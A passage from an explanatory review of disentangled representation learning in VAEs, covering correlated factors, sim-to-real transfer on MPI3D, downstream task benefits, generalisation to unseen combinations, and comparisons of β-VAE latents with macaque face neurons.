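They first prove that a disentangled model cannot match the data exactly if the true factors are correlated and the model's prior treats the latents as independent. Such a model would combine factor values as if they were independent, so it would generate far too many tall people with tiny feet. Any model that does match the data must therefore be entangled. This is worse than the situation in the impossibility theorem, where a disentangled model is one of many equally good ones, because here likelihood training works against disentanglement.

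The noise argument from the earlier section on alignment gives a size to the effect in a simple case. Take two normally distributed factors with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, which change the image in orthogonal directions and by equal amounts. A code with one latent per factor has columns of squared length 1 and 1, so the product is 1. Another code uses the sum and the difference of the factors, each rescaled to variance 1. These latents are independent, and their columns are orthogonal with squared lengths 1.8 and 0.2, so the product is 0.36. If both latents stay active, the mixed code has the lower loss by

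$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{1}{0.36}\approx0.51\,\beta$$

nats per image. Increasing β therefore strengthens the preference for the wrong code.

Träuble and colleagues made five correlated versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D. In one, large objects in 3D Shapes tended to appear at high values of the viewing angle and small objects at low ones. They trained the same six methods as the 2019 study, with six settings per method and five seeds per setting. Of the 180 models trained on the strongest version of this correlation, even the one with the best DCI score mixed size with angle. One of its latents followed the line along which size and angle rise together, and a second, weaker latent followed the perpendicular direction, much like the sum and the difference in the example.

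Two proposed remedies both need extra information. One uses a small number of labels to realign the latents after training. The other trains on pairs of images that share some factors, without labels for which ones. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) gives the usual justification for such pairs, which is that only a few factors change at a time in natural scenes. The algorithm compares the two posteriors latent by latent, selects the latents to treat as shared, and makes the model use the same posterior for those in both images. If two frames of a video show the same large object from different angles, the size latent has to stay the same while the angle latent changes.

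### Photographs of a robot arm

MPI3D allowed a similar test on camera images. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* describes 270 models, which came from training the same six methods, with five settings each and three seeds per setting, separately on the simplified renderings, the realistic renderings and the photographs.

The photographs were the hardest to reconstruct. Models trained and tested on photographs had MIG scores roughly similar to those of models trained and tested on renderings, but the scores varied widely, making a firm comparison difficult. Encoders trained on renderings did poorly on photographs, even though the realistic renderings look almost identical to the photographs.

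*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) measures this drop with the FactorVAE score. A β-TCVAE scored 0.58 when trained and tested on photographs, and the same on the realistic renderings. It scored 0.36 when trained on renderings and tested on photographs, and 0.34 in the other direction, compared with 0.14 for guessing. The paper's own method, which uses supervision, scored above 0.95 when trained and tested on the same kind of image but only 0.49 and 0.56 across the two kinds, even though the factors were exactly the same.

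The choice of method and setting transferred better than the trained encoders did. The best method and setting on the realistic renderings beat a random choice on the photographs 72% of the time, and the best on the simplified renderings did so 78% of the time, well above the 59.6% for transfer between the datasets of the large study. The three versions of MPI3D share the same factors and scene, so the same factors presumably change the most pixels in each. A practitioner who can simulate the scene could therefore tune β on the simulation, but would still have to train on real photographs and deal with the variation between seeds.

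### Whether a factor-aligned code helps with later tasks

In the 2017 paper, Higgins and colleagues expected a disentangled code to make later learning easier, because a simple classifier could read off the relevant factor. Locatello and colleagues tested this by predicting all the factor values from the latent means, using logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled examples.

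Models with higher disentanglement scores had better accuracy on the dSprites datasets and, to some degree, on 3D Shapes. The link was weaker or absent elsewhere, such as on Cars3D. The link is also hard to interpret because some disentanglement scores rise when the code contains more information about the factors, which would improve the predictions however the latents are arranged.

To test whether disentangling allows learning from fewer examples, the researchers divided each model's accuracy with 100 examples by its accuracy with 10,000. If disentangling helps, this ratio should rise with the disentanglement score. It did so reliably only for gradient-boosted trees on 3D Shapes. The ratio is an imperfect measure, because a code that contains almost no information also gets a high ratio when its accuracy is equally poor with 100 examples and with 10,000. Few of the models were well disentangled,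 so the test had little chance to show a benefit.

Predicting every factor at once may also be the wrong test of disentanglement. Logistic regression can combine latents, so it can easily undo a rotation such as the 45-degree mixture. Any advantage should appear in tasks that depend on how the information is arranged. Van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues tested such a task in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019). They used puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a solver has to find the rule behind a grid of pictures and choose the picture that completes it. They trained 3,600 solvers on the codes of 360 unsupervised models, and solvers with more disentangled codes learned faster and from fewer examples.

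Duan and colleagues found that UDR had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the fairness of later classifiers, meaning how little their predictions depend on a sensitive attribute. It had a correlation of 0.56 with how quickly a reinforcement-learning agent learned. The agent with the best code needed about 66% fewer steps than the agent with the worst code to reach a 90% success rate. These are correlations across trained models, so some other property of the better codes could be responsible.

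The evidence on unseen combinations of factor values is less favourable. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero, Ludwig and colleagues ran a stricter test than the 2016 preprint had. They trained three kinds of VAE on dSprites and 3D Shapes with chosen combinations left out, then tested whether the models could reconstruct the missing images.

The models coped when only isolated combinations were missing from training, but failed when a whole range was missing, such as one shape at every position on one side of the image. The degree of disentanglement made no difference. The failure remained even when the group gave the decoder the true factor values, which form a perfectly disentangled code. The problem must therefore be in the decoder, which had not learned to draw a familiar shape in an unfamiliar place. Separate latents for shape and position are not enough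 for the recombination hoped for in the 2017 paper.

Träuble and colleagues were more optimistic because traversals of their models could still produce combinations of factors that were very unlikely in the correlated training data. Even their strongest correlation did not exclude any combination, though it made the least likely ones about 270,000 times rarer than the most likely. They also judged the results by eye, whereas Montero and colleagues measured reconstruction error.

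### Latents and neurons in the monkey brain

In a 2021 paper, Higgins, Chang and colleagues compared β-VAE with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a brain region that helps recognise objects. They recorded single neurons in a face patch, an area of this cortex with neurons that respond mainly to faces, while the monkeys looked at photographs of faces. They then encoded the same photographs with β-VAEs trained on faces.

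If a latent and a neuron track the same feature, such as age, they should rise and fall together across the photographs. The team looked for such one-to-one matches and found more for β-VAE than for the alternatives, which included deep networks trained to classify images and a hand-built model of face perception based on facial shape and texture. The team could also translate the activity of a handful of neurons into the matching latents, and from these the decoder reconstructed faces that were not in its training data.

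Monkeys' brains share some of β-VAE's axes without being constrained to a diagonal posterior, which makes it less likely that the axes are a quirk of that constraint with no meaning outside the model. The team took the result as evidence that disentangling is a plausible learning objective for the visual brain.

A match between β-VAE's latents and neurons cannot show that β-VAE recovers the factors that produced the images. Photographs of faces come with no complete list of true factors, so the match only compares one unlabelled code with another. A neuron that responds to the same feature as the "age/gender" latent from the 2017 paper would not make age and gender a single cause. The brain and β-VAE also both learn from images, so both may encode the directions in which faces vary most. Faces rendered under two overlapping lamps could test whether a match reflects the true factors or only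 this variation. If the neurons tracked each lamp while the latents tracked brightness and contrast, β-VAE would have failed to recover causes that the brain represents.
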